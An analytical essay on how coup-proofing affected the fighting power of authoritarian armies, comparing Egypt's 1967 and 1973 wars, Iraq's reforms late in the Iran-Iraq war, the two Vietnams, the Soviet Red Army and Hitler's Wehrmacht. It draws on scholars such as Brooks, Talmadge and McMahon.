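Amer, by then a field marshal, doubled his officers' pay, sped up their promotion and gave them cars and summer houses. One colonel remembered him ordering a Fiat for a junior officer on the back of a torn cigarette packet. The officers were much more grateful to Amer than to Nasser. When Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, bombing wrecked much of the air force at its bases, and Nasser wanted a new air force commander. Amer refused to give up Sidqi Mahmoud, who still held the post in 1967, when the air force was again bombed at its bases. In 1962 Nasser tried to ease Amer out of his command by offering him a seat on a new presidential council, but he backed down after armed paratroopers demonstrated outside his house. Nasser had accepted the usual loss of competence by putting a friend in command, but the army protected Amer against him.

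Nasser got his own candidate, General Mohamed Fawzi, appointed chief of staff in 1964, but Amer set up a separate ground forces command to do the chief of staff's work and left Fawzi with the paperwork. In 1966 Amer's security aides moved about 300 officers and put loyalists in charge of field units.

In the training year before the 1967 war, the army held no brigade-sized exercises, used about 5 percent of its training fuel, and fired an average of one shot per tank. Only 19 percent of the infantry could read, partly because security officials distrusted educated recruits. Coup-proofing doesn't explain all of this. Egypt had as many as 70,000 men fighting in Yemen's civil war, which used up money and taught them little about facing tanks. Fawzi complained in his memoirs that gunners in Yemen fired to reassure their own side and that officers were promoted to lift morale, according to Manosevitz's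 2015 review of the English edition, *Reconstructing A Shattered Egyptian Army*.

On the morning of 5 June 1967, Amer and the air force chief were flying to inspect the troops in the Sinai, and the senior field commanders were waiting for them at a desert airfield. Israel attacked while Amer was in the air and destroyed 304 Egyptian planes on the ground (Gawrych, 1996, *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*). The next day Amer decided to retreat and gave Fawzi 20 minutes to draft the plan. Egypt lost about 80 percent of its ground equipment and suffered more than 10,000 casualties. A better-run army might also have lost its planes, but it would probably have saved more men and tanks.

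### Rebuilding the army

Amer lost his command within days of the defeat. He and his followers plotted to get it back, Nasser arrested them, and Amer died in custody in September, officially by suicide. Nasser replaced the senior command, according to Wenig's *Mubarak's Wars*, both to reform the army and to contain it politically. Sudduth argues that rulers weaken their armies when officers are unable to strike back. The defeat left Egypt's officers in that position, but Nasser used the opportunity to build a stronger army.

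Fawzi took over as commander and became war minister in 1968. His memoirs are a main source for the reforms, but they flatter him. Manosevitz notes that, by his own account, Fawzi seems to have made no mistakes. According to Middle East Quarterly's *Reconstructing a Shattered Egyptian Army* (2015), he often overstates his own role, and the English version sometimes calls brigades divisions, which makes them appear three times as large.

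Fawzi began with a defensive line on the canal's west bank, partly to show his soldiers that they could hold off the Israelis. He wanted the army to answer to civilian authority and to prepare for foreign enemies instead of domestic ones. Binkley writes in a review of *Reconstructing a Shattered Egyptian Army* that Fawzi tried to make military plans and political goals support each other, first with Nasser and then with Anwar Sadat, who became president when Nasser died in September 1970. Before the war, rival camps had set the plans and the goals.

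Training took the most time. Fawzi reckoned that Egypt could match the number of Israel's planes in six months but would need two and a half years to train its air force to use them. He sent a whole air wing to the Soviet Union and aimed to graduate 300 to 400 pilots a year. The army also began to call up large numbers of secondary-school and university graduates and kept many of them in uniform until the war. They were useful in the engineers and the missile units. The Sagger, for example, a Soviet anti-tank missile that a soldier steered by joystick as it flew, took a lot of practice.

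Nasser wanted Soviet trainers to command Egyptian units. Fawzi objected at first, then accepted advisers throughout the army, including one beside himself. In 1970, after Israeli planes had bombed deep inside Egypt, Soviet crews manned Egypt's air defences and Soviet pilots flew some of its planes. The Egyptians also learned from the War of Attrition, the fighting along the canal in 1969–70. Their air force analysed every engagement and sometimes copied Israeli tactics.

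The canal was about 200 metres wide, and behind it the Israelis had built a sand rampart 20 to 25 metres high. Engineers had to remove 1,500 cubic metres of sand to open one gap for tanks. With explosives and a bulldozer, this took sixty men five or six hours without enemy fire. At the end of 1971 a young officer suggested washing the sand away with water pumps. The army tested the idea, bought 300 British pumps and then 150 stronger German ones, and cut the time to two hours. Under Amer, by contrast, a report that the defences against Israel were failing had ended up in his safe, where Fawzi later found it.

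Engineers built 2,000 kilometres of roads and tracks leading to the canal, and the troops rehearsed the crossing again and again. Every unit, bridge and piece of equipment had a fixed destination and time of arrival.

### October 1973

At 2.20 pm on 6 October, 8,000 Egyptian commandos and infantrymen began crossing the Suez Canal in 1,000 rubber boats. Further waves followed at fifteen-minute intervals. By dawn Egypt had about 50,000 men and 400 tanks on the east bank. It had lost 15 planes and 20 tanks, and 280 of its men had been killed. The army's studies had predicted 17,000 casualties in the crossing, and Soviet advisers had expected as many as 35,000 in the first four days.

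On 8 October an Israeli armoured division attacked the bridgeheads. It began the day with 183 working tanks and ended it with about 100. The Egyptians had less success with the commandos they flew deep into the Sinai by helicopter to delay Israeli reserves. By one Israeli estimate, they lost 1,100 of the 1,700 men.

The turning point came on 14 October, when Egypt attacked towards the Sinai's mountain passes, 50 to 55 kilometres from the canal. Sadat had ordered the attack after Israel drove back Egypt's ally Syria and the Syrian president, Hafez al-Asad, asked for help. The chief of staff, General Saad el-Shazly, and the commanders of both field armies objected because the tanks would leave the protection of Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles. The war minister, Ahmad Ismail Ali, could only get the attack postponed by a day. Egypt lost about 250 tanks on 14 October, compared with 240 in the first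 eight days of the war.

The next night Israeli troops crossed the canal westward, near a weak point between the two Egyptian armies. For a day and a half from late morning on 16 October, they could get no more tanks across, which left a few hundred paratroopers and about thirty tanks nearly cut off on the west bank. Egyptian infantry still fought stubbornly for the roads on the east side. But the Second Army's headquarters underestimated the crossing and sent small forces against it one after another, and headquarters in Cairo then did the same.

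Shazly went to the front on 18 October and came back two days later, convinced that the army must bring four armoured brigades back across the canal within 24 hours. Ismail refused because he feared that a withdrawal would set off a panic like that of 1967, and Sadat did not want to give up any ground. Shazly insisted that Sadat come to headquarters and decide in person. Sadat heard the other generals while Shazly sat silent, then ruled that not one soldier would withdraw. He then decided to accept a ceasefire. By 23 October the Israelis had cut off the Third Army.

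### Brooks: who has the final say?

The political scientist Risa Brooks (2008), in *Shaping Strategy*, attributes the difference between Nasser's war and Sadat's largely to relations between the ruler and his officers. In her theory, two conditions matter: how deeply political and military leaders disagree about security and the army's own interests, and whether one side has the upper hand. Together they affect four things:

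- how freely the two sides share information about the army's abilities
- how well they fit military plans to political aims
- how honestly the army judges itself and its enemies
- how clear it is who can approve or veto a plan

The worst case arises when political and military leaders share power and disagree deeply, because each side then guards its information and fights over the right to decide. Egypt was in this position in 1967. Nasser sent troops into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships while he and Amer were competing for control of military policy. Brooks writes that Nasser admitted he had a poor idea of how badly the army would perform.

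Sadat had the upper hand over his generals. In June 1971 he told his commanders to plan within their abilities, and said that holding even ten centimetres of the Sinai would change Egypt's political position. In January 1972 he listened to his generals, most of whom wanted to wait and then fight for the whole peninsula. The war minister, Muhammad Sadiq, argued that Egypt first needed 250,000 well-trained men and an air force that could challenge Israel's. Sadat overruled them, and the army prepared for a limited war that it could fight.

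Fawzi's career supports Brooks. As chief of staff in 1966 he knew the army was in trouble but could do little about it, and once Amer had gone he could act. But the defeat also put Israeli troops on the canal, so Nasser and his officers agreed about the main danger. McMahon and Slantchev would expect a ruler to be safe with a stronger army in that situation. Brooks's book is about how leaders choose strategies, so her theory is better at explaining why Egypt chose a war that suited its army than why Egyptian infantrymen stood their ground against tanks.

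### Other explanations

Surprise helped Egypt greatly on the first day. Israel's plans assumed about 48 hours' warning, but its leaders got only nine and a half and were told the wrong hour for the attack. Only about 460 reservists were holding the forts along the canal. Egypt achieved this surprise by telling its own officers about the attack as late as possible.

| Who learned the date | Time before the attack |
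|---|---|
| War minister and chief of staff | 14 days |
| Commanders of the two field armies | 5 days |
| Division commanders | 3 days |
| Brigade commanders | 2 days |
| Battalion and company commanders | 1 day |
| Platoon commanders | 6 hours |

Rulers who fear coups often withhold information from their officers. In 1973 this secrecy helped the Egyptian army, but only because the men had already rehearsed their tasks. Surprise explains less of Egypt's success on 8 October, when the Israelis knew what they faced and still lost heavily.

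Missiles explain more of that day. Anti-aircraft batteries covered the first twenty kilometres or so of the Sinai, and the Egyptians stopped after twelve to fifteen. Israeli pilots could not support their tanks properly, and the tanks had too little infantry and artillery with them to deal with soldiers carrying Sagger anti-tank missiles. Most of these weapons came from the Soviet Union, but Soviet arms alone did not make the difference, because Egypt had had them since the 1950s and lost them by the hundred in 1967. Syria had similar missiles and attacked at the same time, yet Israel had pushed its army off the Golan Heights by 10 October. The comparison is loose, since Israel sent most of its air power there first and the Syrians had no canal to shelter behind.

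Limited aims and a detailed plan best fit the course of the war. Relations between Sadat and his generals were much the same on 14 October as on 6 October, so they can't explain why the army did so much worse on the 14th. The difference was in the task. The army had prepared for months to cross the canal and stayed under the cover of its air-defence missiles, but it attacked the passes beyond that cover at two days' notice. The Israeli crossing then required quick, unplanned decisions, which the army made slowly. Egyptian soldiers could improvise on a small scale. When the pumps turned the gaps in the sand wall into mud a metre deep, engineers laid down wood, stones and metal nets, but commanders of divisions and armies were much worse at improvising.

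These explanations depend partly on Brooks's. Before the army could plan around missiles, someone had to admit that the air force could not beat Israel's, and Amer's command had been poor at admitting such weaknesses. Changed relations among the top leaders probably made the good plan possible, and the plan spared the army the kind of fighting it still did badly.

### What Sadat did not relax

In 1971, more than two years before the war, Sadat removed Fawzi, who had rebuilt the army, for his alleged part in a coup plot. On 24 October 1972 Sadat called his commanders to his home to tell them to prepare for war. Hosni Mubarak, then head of the air force, remembered an inspiring speech, but Wenig points out that a transcript published in 1974 records a furious argument. Sadat dismissed Sadiq, and the deputy war minister and the commanders of the navy and the Cairo military district also lost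 their posts. The Cairo command had little to do with crossing the canal, but a plotter would have needed its troops.

Sadiq's successor, Ismail, had also judged the army unready for war when he was head of intelligence, but unlike Sadiq he followed orders. He and Shazly had disliked each other since a quarrel in the Congo in 1960, so the two most senior officers were unlikely to conspire together. Sadat had a loyal minister at the top and an able planner below him. In Talmadge's terms, training had moved a long way towards the practices of conventional war, but command and the most senior appointments had moved much less.

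Ismail's obedience did harm on 14 October, when he carried out an advance toward the passes that he too had thought an unnecessary gamble. Sadat knew the objections to leaving the missile cover, but he ordered the attack anyway because he needed Syria as an ally and money from the Arab oil states.

Shazly lost his post that winter, on 12 December by his own account. Mubarak, who had said little at the meeting in October 1972, became vice president in 1975.

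## Why did Iraq's army fight better in 1986–1988?

Iraq retrained part of its army during its war with Iran, whereas Egypt had retrained its whole army between two wars. In February 1986 Iran captured al-Faw, the peninsula that gave Iraq its access to the Persian Gulf, and weeks of Iraqi counterattacks failed to win it back. In April 1988 the Iraqis retook it in 35 hours. Between the two battles Saddam Hussein relaxed many of his precautions against coups, mainly for the Republican Guard, the force that protected him from the rest of the army.

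### Coup-proofing before the war

The Baath Party seized power in 1968 with the help of army officers. Within two weeks Saddam and his cousin Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, who became president, had removed those officers. Saddam escorted one of them at gunpoint on his way to a new post as ambassador to Morocco. In 1970 the party set up the Popular Army, a militia to counterbalance the regular army. It grew to 100,000 members by 1979, 250,000 by 1980 and about half a million by 1987.

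Bakr resigned in July 1979 and Saddam became president. At a meeting of party leaders that month, Saddam announced that he had discovered a Syrian plot, and security officers arrested the supposed plotters in the audience. He then gave guns to those who remained and made them help execute their colleagues. The rest of the party received videotapes of the purge. The purge struck politicians more than soldiers, but Saddam also feared the army. One of his generals said that Saddam compared it to a "pet tiger".

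Talmadge finds that when Iraq entered the war in September 1980, it was using nearly the full set of coup-prevention practices in promotion, training, command and information. Saddam promoted several lieutenant colonels straight to major general and gave them divisions, skipping the commands in between. In a taped conversation from December 1980, a division commander told him that a good officer had missed promotion to brigade commander only because he was not in the party. Saddam allowed the promotion, but only after a long discussion of whether the officer could be trusted.

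Popular Army recruits trained for about two months, mostly with small arms. Few regular officers trained abroad on their new Soviet weapons, because Saddam feared they would come back as communists. Commanders referred even small decisions to Baghdad and could not retreat unless the enemy outnumbered them by a set ratio. The Popular Army and the Republican Guard each answered to Saddam outside the regular chain of command.

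Officers were afraid to talk to one another in case someone accused them of plotting. They also hid their losses, because Saddam might execute a commander who admitted failure. Senior officers later said they often learned what was happening at the front from the news media before they heard it from their own commanders.

### What it cost against Iran

Iraq invaded with about 2,750 tanks against about 500 working Iranian tanks, and in places its troops outnumbered the Iranians by six to one. The advance largely stopped after a week. In Khorramshahr, a border town of 70,000, about 3,000 Iranian soldiers and several thousand Revolutionary Guards held out for four weeks with little more than rifles, grenades and petrol bombs. The Iraqis had never practised street fighting, so they gave a special forces brigade and a Republican Guard brigade an improvised course in it. They suffered 8,000 casualties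 taking the town.

Iraqi tank crews could not fire on the move, gunners set their fuses wrongly, and the air force and army barely coordinated. But the engineers were good enough to get an armoured division across the Karun River in the dark, and supplies generally arrived. Talmadge suggests that Saddam had little to fear from officers who could build bridges and deliver fuel. Poverty or culture, the usual explanations for bad armies, should have weakened the engineers as well.

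By May 1982 Iran had driven out the Iraqi invaders and taken perhaps 45,000 prisoners. Popular Army units tended to break first, although the regime had chosen their members for loyalty. Other units stayed in hopeless positions because Saddam had forbidden them to give up ground. He had twelve generals shot. Iran then invaded Iraq, and the war settled into a stalemate resembling the trench warfare of the First World War. In 1984 the Iranians built a 17-kilometre floating bridge across the southern marshes, and Iraqi aircraft did nothing to stop them. According to one history of the Iraqi forces, this was because Saddam discouraged the army and air force from working together in case they planned a coup.

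A Popular Army division was holding most of al-Faw when the Iranians landed in 1986, and it panicked within two days. Its commanders were slow to report how badly the battle was going, so Baghdad kept expecting the main attack elsewhere. The Republican Guard joined the counterattack and failed too.

In May 1986 Saddam sent four divisions to seize the Iranian town of Mehran, hoping to exchange it for al-Faw. The general in charge wanted to take the heights above the town, but Saddam refused because this would have required elite troops who were guarding Baghdad. The Iranians then attacked from those heights. The general's request for air support had to go through Baghdad, and by the time approval came his men had retreated. Saddam recalled him and probably had him executed.

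### Why Saddam changed his methods

Saddam had made small changes earlier in the war. From 1982 he promoted some officers who had fought well, whether or not they belonged to the Ba'ath Party, and he began to pick Republican Guard commanders from the army's best tank battalions instead of from among his relatives. Even so, one general thought many Guard commanders were still brave but incompetent in 1986.

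After al-Faw, officers openly blamed Saddam and his circle. A Hungarian diplomatic report from Baghdad in April 1986 described commanders demanding a free hand. At meetings in July 1986 and March 1987, Saddam's generals convinced him that Iraq could not win by sitting behind its defences, and that the Guard could not attack successfully under the old rules. In a recording from late March 1987, a commander pleads for a month or six weeks to train each battalion.

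Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, argues that Saddam made the reforms because he had come to see Iran as a greater threat to his rule than his enemies at home. This is close to McMahon and Slantchev's argument that a grave foreign threat makes a strong army safer for its ruler. But Saddam waited four years to reform the army after Iran invaded in July 1982, by which time a US intelligence estimate had already concluded that Iraq had essentially lost the war. He had to recognise the danger before he would act on it, and his officers had good reason to hide bad news from him.

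Saddam may have had other motives too. The threat at home may have eased, since Shiite opponents tried to assassinate him five times in 1981 and twice in 1982, but only once more, in 1987. He may also have given way to his angry generals because he needed them. That second motive is hard to separate from Talmadge's explanation, since a ruler who fears defeat has more reason to listen to his generals.

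### The new Republican Guard

The Guard had two brigades in the early years of the war and 25 or 28 by the end, depending on the historian. Reference books left out most of this growth because they listed divisions rather than brigades. *The Military Balance* gave the Guard one division throughout, but an Iraqi division could contain as many as ten brigades.

Saddam gave the Republican Guard's top post to an officer with a strong battlefield record, dismissed incompetent friends and relatives, and searched the rest of the army for its best officers. *Lessons Learned* (Pelletiere and Johnson 1991), a US Army War College study, reports that college students also served in the Guard's infantry brigades. Saddam took Guard units out of the front line and had them retrain from the squad upwards. They practised attacking full-size copies of Iranian positions, and some firing ranges ran day and night.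 The training was so hard that many officers no longer wanted to serve in the Guard, and Saddam had to offer better pay and benefits.

Saddam Hussein rotated officers less often, withdrew many of the political commissars and let the army and air force talk to each other directly. Commanders in the field could now make many decisions without asking Baghdad. Five regular armoured and mechanised divisions received extra training.

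The Republican Guard improved gradually, becoming steadier under fire before it learned to coordinate its infantry, tanks and artillery. When Iran attacked Basra, Iraq's second city, in January 1987, some ordinary infantry units fell apart while Guard units held the line. But Iraq's counterattack failed. The infantry veered south-west and the tanks south-east, and the artillery gave neither much help.

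### The offensives of 1988

Iraq attacked al-Faw on 17 April 1988, the first day of Ramadan, after moving troops to make an attack in the north seem likely. A Guard naval infantry brigade landed on the southern coast behind the Iranian lines. Other Guard units attacked from the south while a regular corps advanced from the north, and the two forces met as planned. Two of the specially trained regular divisions, the 6th Armoured and the 1st Mechanised, had leading roles.

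| | Iraqi counterattacks, February–March 1986 | Iraqi offensive, April 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi troops | 25,000–32,000 by the end | About 100,000 |
| Iranian troops | 20,000–25,000, well dug in | 5,000–15,000, in unfinished defences |
| Chemical weapons | Heavy use, but wind and rain scattered much of the gas | Heavy use of nerve gas |
| Coordination | Tanks, infantry and aircraft mostly attacked separately | Landings, artillery, aircraft and several divisions worked to one plan |
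| Result | Almost no ground regained | Peninsula retaken in 35 hours |

Four more victories followed. In May the Iraqis drove the Iranians from the approaches to Basra within hours. In June they captured Mehran and then the Majnoon Islands, an oil-rich part of the marshes. In July they advanced 40 kilometres into Iran near Dehloran, took about 2,500 prisoners and withdrew. Iran accepted a ceasefire that left the border roughly where it had been in 1980.

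### Gas, foreign help and an exhausted enemy

Iraq had used chemical weapons since 1983. In 1986 these weapons stopped the Iranian advance at al-Faw but did not help the Iraqis retake the peninsula, so gas alone cannot explain the victories of 1988. It may still have contributed a great deal. The Iraqis opened all five offensives with it, so we cannot see how the new Guard would have attacked without it. Training may also have made the gas more effective. Pelletiere and Johnson say that the Iraqis learned to aim it at enemy artillery, supplies and command posts, which required accurate gunners and good intelligence.

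Foreign money and weapons don't explain the timing of the improvement well. Iraq received an estimated $25–35 billion in military aid between 1981 and 1983, years before its army fought better. It had almost five times as many tanks as Iran in 1984 and about six times as many in 1986, and Talmadge doubts that this small increase in its advantage explains the change.

American intelligence is harder to rule out as a cause. In February 1986 US officials complained that Iraq was unable or unwilling to act on the information they supplied, which suggests the Iraqi command was wasting it. But a White House message that October was about expanding the intelligence, so Iraq may have begun receiving better information just as it became better able to use it.

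Iran's exhaustion is the most serious rival explanation. Iran may have lost 50,000 men between December 1986 and April 1987, mostly in its attacks around Basra, and it struggled to find recruits afterwards. Pelletiere and Johnson consider the main battle of that campaign the decisive one of the war. Iraq won it largely with fixed defences and massive artillery fire, before most of the Guard's retraining had taken effect. If they are right, Iraq's old methods had already broken Iran's army before the retrained Guard defeated it.

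By 1988 many Iranians would not fight. Near Basra they left behind more than 100 tanks, many of them undamaged, and some escaped in commandeered cars and buses. The Iraqis there had at least three times as many men and perhaps fifteen to twenty times as many tanks, so they didn't need to be very good to win. Kenneth Pollack, a historian of Arab armies whose work Talmadge often relies on, thinks the improvement was real but modest. He credits better staff planning, and thinks that most units followed a memorised script without understanding the ideas behind it.

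The 1980 invasion is the best evidence that the reforms mattered. Iraq also had surprise, more men and far more tanks then, but its divisions never coordinated an attack like the one on al-Faw. The main difference is that the Iranians fought hard in 1980. In the 1988 offensives they mounted only one serious counterattack, near Basra. It inflicted significant casualties, but the Iraqis defeated it by combining aircraft and artillery with their ground troops. The reforms probably explain why Iraq could carry out complicated attacks at all, while Iran's collapse explains much of the speed of Iraq's victories and its low losses.

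Iran's exhaustion cannot explain why Republican Guard units held at Basra in 1987 when ordinary units broke, since both fought the same enemy. But the Guard also had better officers, pay and equipment, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of training or of commanders' freedom to make decisions. Training probably mattered a great deal, since the 6th Armoured and 1st Mechanised divisions fought well in 1988 without belonging to the Guard.

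### Can an army of loyalists fight well?

McMahon (2015), in *Protecting the State*, argues that choosing loyalists helped Iraq's army, though Talmadge's account might suggest that the army improved because Saddam stopped choosing them. McMahon uses "stacking" to mean recruiting and promoting soldiers because of their political, social or economic ties to the regime. In his model with Slantchev, a ruler could safely give larger armies to men who already benefited from the regime. McMahon adds that the extra weapons and freedom to act may more than make up for choosing from a smaller group. People with ties to the regime also tend to get better schooling and health care, so they may be more capable recruits.

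McMahon thinks earlier studies made stacking look harmful because they compared stacked armies with those of stable democracies, which is like judging a medicine by comparing patients with healthy people. He instead compares the Republican Guard with the rest of the Iraqi army, which is a fairer test because Saddam had reason to fear both.

After 1986, the Republican Guard's senior officers were still overwhelmingly Sunnis from Saddam's home region of Tikrit, so he could give it tanks and freedom of action at less risk. But the Guard had been close to Saddam from the start and had still fought badly. In 1981 one of its armoured brigades lost more than a third of its tanks in a failed counterattack near Abadan. The Popular Army, which was full of party loyalists, was the worst force Iraq had. Loyalty made it safer for Saddam to improve the Guard, but the Guard improved only when he trained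 it and promoted men who could fight.

Expansion also limited how far Saddam could rely on personal ties. His tribe was too small to fill even one brigade, so most of the men in the enlarged Guard had to come from outside it.

### What Saddam kept and what he took back

Saddam kept control of the armed forces. He still decided who held senior commands, and he removed several officers after the fighting at Basra in 1987. The Guard, the regular army and the Popular Army kept separate chains of command. As he sent the enlarged Guard to the front, he created a Special Republican Guard to protect him in Baghdad and staffed it mainly with members of the original Guard. He could risk enlarging the Guard partly because this new force protected him against it. He also tightened his hold on the civilian government by removing officials who were not relatives or long-time associates.

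According to Talmadge, Saddam removed much of the Republican Guard's top leadership as soon as the war ended. One general recalled that Saddam had dismissed men who came through the war as heroes, accusing them "of something or another". McMahon and Slantchev find that at least three-quarters of the surviving high command kept their posts or were promoted, but they are describing a different group. Saddam may have kept most of his senior staff while removing the Guard commanders whose victories had made them famous. Talmadge relies on a biography of Saddam and the general's recollection, so the extent of the Guard purge is uncertain.

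Talmadge argues that after the war with Iran, Saddam again came to fear threats from within and returned to his old practices, which explains why Iraq fought poorly against American-led forces in 1991 and 2003. Her argument is plausible, but the 1991 defeat is weak evidence for it. Pelletiere and Johnson, writing as American troops faced the Iraqis in the Gulf, pointed out that Iraq had never met an effective air force. The Guard of 1988 would almost certainly have lost too. The difference between Iraqi units in 1991 is more telling, since some surrendered on first contact while others stood and fought.

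## How did some dictatorships keep tight control and still fight well?

Saddam Hussein improved his army by loosening his control over part of it, and he tightened that control again when the war ended. North Vietnam's communist leaders never loosened control of their army, which had party committees and political officers throughout. Their army still fought well enough to conquer South Vietnam, whose rulers interfered in their own army just as much. Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union in the later years of the Second World War, also had formidable armies under close political control.

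### North and South Vietnam

Talmadge compares the two Vietnams because they were alike. France had ruled both, and the 1954 Geneva conference divided the country in two. They had roughly equal populations, mostly poor peasants, and both had authoritarian governments. The South had more educated people, far more American equipment and, by the early 1970s, more than a million men under arms. The two armies differed mainly in how their rulers interfered with them.

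| Area | South Vietnam | North Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Under 2 percent of the officers promoted in 1968 owed it to combat | Leaders usually had to belong to the party, but rose by military skill |
| Training | 66 percent of combat battalions did none in the first half of 1969 | New soldiers trained for three months, with about two weeks on politics |
| Command | The president could give orders directly to regiments, and elite units had their own chains of command | Commanders made the decisions in battle |
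| Information | Agents watched officers, and the president discouraged generals from meeting | Units met to criticise their own performance, and generals argued over strategy |

South Vietnam's rulers had good reason to fear their officers. In 1954 the army's chief boasted that he could start a coup with a telephone call. Paratroopers and marines tried to overthrow President Ngo Dinh Diem in 1960, two pilots bombed his palace in 1962, and officers killed him in November 1963. Five more coups followed within about two years. Nguyen Van Thieu, one of the generals who came to power, led the country until 1975 and kept most of Diem's methods. In 1967 American advisers rated three division commanders "flatly incompetent". The ruling generals agreed but kept them in place because Thieu needed the commanders' support. Two of the three lost their divisions in 1969, and the army then put them in charge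 of training.

Fear was not the only obstacle to training in the South. The army also governed the countryside, and generals often refused to release troops because they needed them to run their provinces. Talmadge's sources also have biases. Much of what she reports about the South comes from frustrated American advisers and from generals explaining a defeat, and much about the North comes from Hanoi's official history. Captured documents and interviews with prisoners and defectors support her account of Northern training, but the claim that Ho Chi Minh received candid reports every day rests mostly on the official history.

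### From Ap Bac to Kontum

On 2 January 1963 about 1,200 South Vietnamese troops, with armoured carriers and artillery, attacked about 350 communist fighters near Ap Bac, a hamlet in the Mekong Delta. The fighters had dug hidden positions along the canals and held their fire until the attackers were close. Within about five minutes they brought down four helicopters. The South Vietnamese division commander's plan depended on armour and militia under the command of the province chief, who did not answer to him. One militia commander asked at least three times to attack, and the province chief refused each time, apparently because he feared losing troops he needed to govern. The communists slipped away that night through the one side the attackers had left open.

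Captain Ly Tong Ba, who led the armoured carriers at Ap Bac, hesitated for hours before crossing a canal, and his attack failed. In 1972, as a colonel, he defended the city of Kontum against several North Vietnamese regiments. At first he had no authority over the Rangers and paratroopers around him. After his own regiments replaced the Rangers, he rehearsed the defence daily and held the city. American B-52 bombers saved him at least once, so control of his troops doesn't fully explain the result, but he did much better when he had it.

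The best evidence from inside the South's army comes from its 1st Division, which was stationed near the border with the North. From 1966 Thieu chose its commanders for their fighting record. His first choice, Ngo Quang Truong, picked his battalion commanders the same way, and the division's rapid-reaction company trained regularly and realistically. When some 8,000 North Vietnamese and allied troops attacked Hue in January 1968, that company had only about 50 men inside the old walled city. Truong held on to his headquarters in one corner of the old city, called in his battalions from outside, and fought for weeks to retake the rest. His men held out and began to regain ground on their own before US Marines with heavy weapons helped finish the battle.

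In 1971 South Vietnam sent 17,000 men into Laos to cut North Vietnam's supply routes. The paratroop and marine commanders ignored the general in charge, who could not discipline them because President Thieu regarded the paratroopers as his best protection against a coup. Paratroopers fired anti-tank rockets from too close for the warheads to arm, then reported that the weapons were faulty. Armoured units abandoned two-thirds of their vehicles. The 1st Division reached its objective and fought its way back, though one battalion in its rear guard had only 32 survivors.

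Thieu may have treated this division differently simply because Truong was able, loyal and far from Saigon. Talmadge points out that other regions were equally exposed to the North, and that many of the division's soldiers had joined a revolt against the government in 1966. But Truong had helped put down that revolt, so Thieu already had evidence of his loyalty. Hue is also more than 600 kilometres from Saigon, too far for a division commander to seize the palace quickly.

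South Vietnam's 18th Division fits the theory badly. In April 1975, as the rest of the army collapsed, it held the town of Xuan Loc for 11 days against a North Vietnamese corps. The division had no outstanding record, and it belonged to the part of the army that, under the theory, should have fought poorly. Its commander had studied the ground and hidden his artillery so well that enemy gunners could not find it. Good local leadership could evidently sometimes overcome a bad system, but not often enough to save South Vietnam.

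### A party's officers and a president's officers

North Vietnam's leading generals were also party leaders. Vo Nguyen Giap, the most famous of them, sat on the Politburo while serving as defence minister and commander-in-chief. The Politburo's membership changed only twice between 1946 and 1975, both times because a member died. A general who wanted power would have had to overthrow the whole party, which he had helped to build and which had given him his career, rather than just arrest one man.

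The party's loyalty test also excluded few people. In some units 90 percent of the soldiers counted as party members, many through its youth groups. A ruler who must choose officers from his own sect or home region may lose most of the able candidates, but a party that admits nearly everyone and then promotes the best fighters loses very few. Hanoi relaxed the test when it needed more officers, as during the war against France.

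Political officers let Vietnam's communist party watch its commanders without replacing them with worse ones. They taught doctrine, looked after morale and helped soldiers with personal problems. In 1952, when the party had too few communist officers, it required political officers to approve all orders, even in platoons. Prisoners and defectors later reported that in the 1960s the military commander usually had the final word in combat. The system still caused quarrels, and there were a few reliable reports of commanders shooting their political officers. Hanoi abolished dual command after the war.

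South Vietnam also had a ruling party, the Can Lao, a secret organization run by Diem's brother. It had cells throughout the army, often without the unit commander's knowledge. Some generals had so many informers on their staffs that they hesitated to plan real operations with those staffs. North Vietnam also used party cells to watch officers, but its cells worked openly and shared the commander's aim of winning the war. The Can Lao's cells existed to protect Diem's family, and a commander who fought too well had reason to fear them.

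### The Red Army after October 1942

In October 1942 Stalin ended the commissars' equal share of command, which had given them a veto over orders, but he kept them on as deputy commanders for political affairs. The secret police also continued to watch officers, from 1943 through a military counter-intelligence service known as SMERSH that reported to Stalin.

The Red Army won major victories after dual command ended, but that reform was probably one part of a wider change in which commanders gained freedom to fight. In November 1942 the Red Army surrounded more than 250,000 German and allied soldiers at Stalingrad, and in the summer of 1944 it shattered Germany's Army Group Centre in Belarus within weeks. Soviet generals had begun planning the Stalingrad attack in September, before dual command ended, and the six weeks between the reform and the attack were too short to remake an army. In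 early 1943 the Soviets overreached and lost Kharkov to a German counterattack. Experience, the growing output of Soviet factories, American trucks and Stalin's greater willingness to listen to his generals all contributed to the later victories. The episode still shows that an army can improve greatly while the secret police watch its officers.

### Hitler's generals

Hitler controlled his army personally rather than through a party committee. From 1934, German soldiers swore an oath to him by name. He took command of the armed forces in 1938 and made himself head of the army in December 1941. He also built a parallel force, the Waffen-SS, which eventually numbered several hundred thousand men.

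Talmadge notes that Hitler hired and fired officers largely for their performance in combat, especially before some of them tried to kill him in July 1944. In late 1942 he put his adjutant, Rudolf Schmundt, in charge of army personnel, and Schmundt promoted younger men for success at the front instead of seniority. Many of these men owed Hitler careers that the old officer corps would have denied them, so promotion on merit could itself produce loyalty.

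Hitler's other methods mostly left officers' skills alone. He paid senior commanders secret allowances and gave some of them large gifts. Waffen-SS divisions at the front generally fought under army command, so they did not divide command on the battlefield as South Vietnam's paratroopers did. In December 1943 he introduced political officers of his own, but they advised commanders on indoctrination and could not overrule them. Terror also helped hold the army together, as military courts had at least 15,000 German soldiers executed during the war. Executions may keep soldiers from fleeing, but they do not explain why the German army continued to coordinate tanks and infantry well.

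After the bomb plot, Hitler gave more weight to loyalty. He gave command of the army's reserve and training organisation, whose staff had run the plot, to Heinrich Himmler, head of the SS. In January 1945 he also gave Himmler an army group facing the Soviet advance on Berlin, although Himmler's only experience of field command was a few weeks on the upper Rhine that winter. Himmler did badly, and by March Hitler had replaced him with Gotthard Heinrici, an experienced defensive commander who had never joined the Nazi party, so even then he did not apply the loyalty test to every post. Germany was already losing when Hitler changed his methods, and it was short of fuel, aircraft and trained men, so the defeats of 1945 are weak evidence of how much the change harmed the army.

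### Why could these rulers afford able officers?

Talmadge argues that regimes with strong institutions and a peaceful history with their officers have little to fear from them. Such a regime is free to train a good army but may not bother, because training is expensive. It also needs a motive, either a strong enemy or an ambition to take territory. North Vietnam fits this argument well because it had no serious coup problem and wanted to conquer the South.

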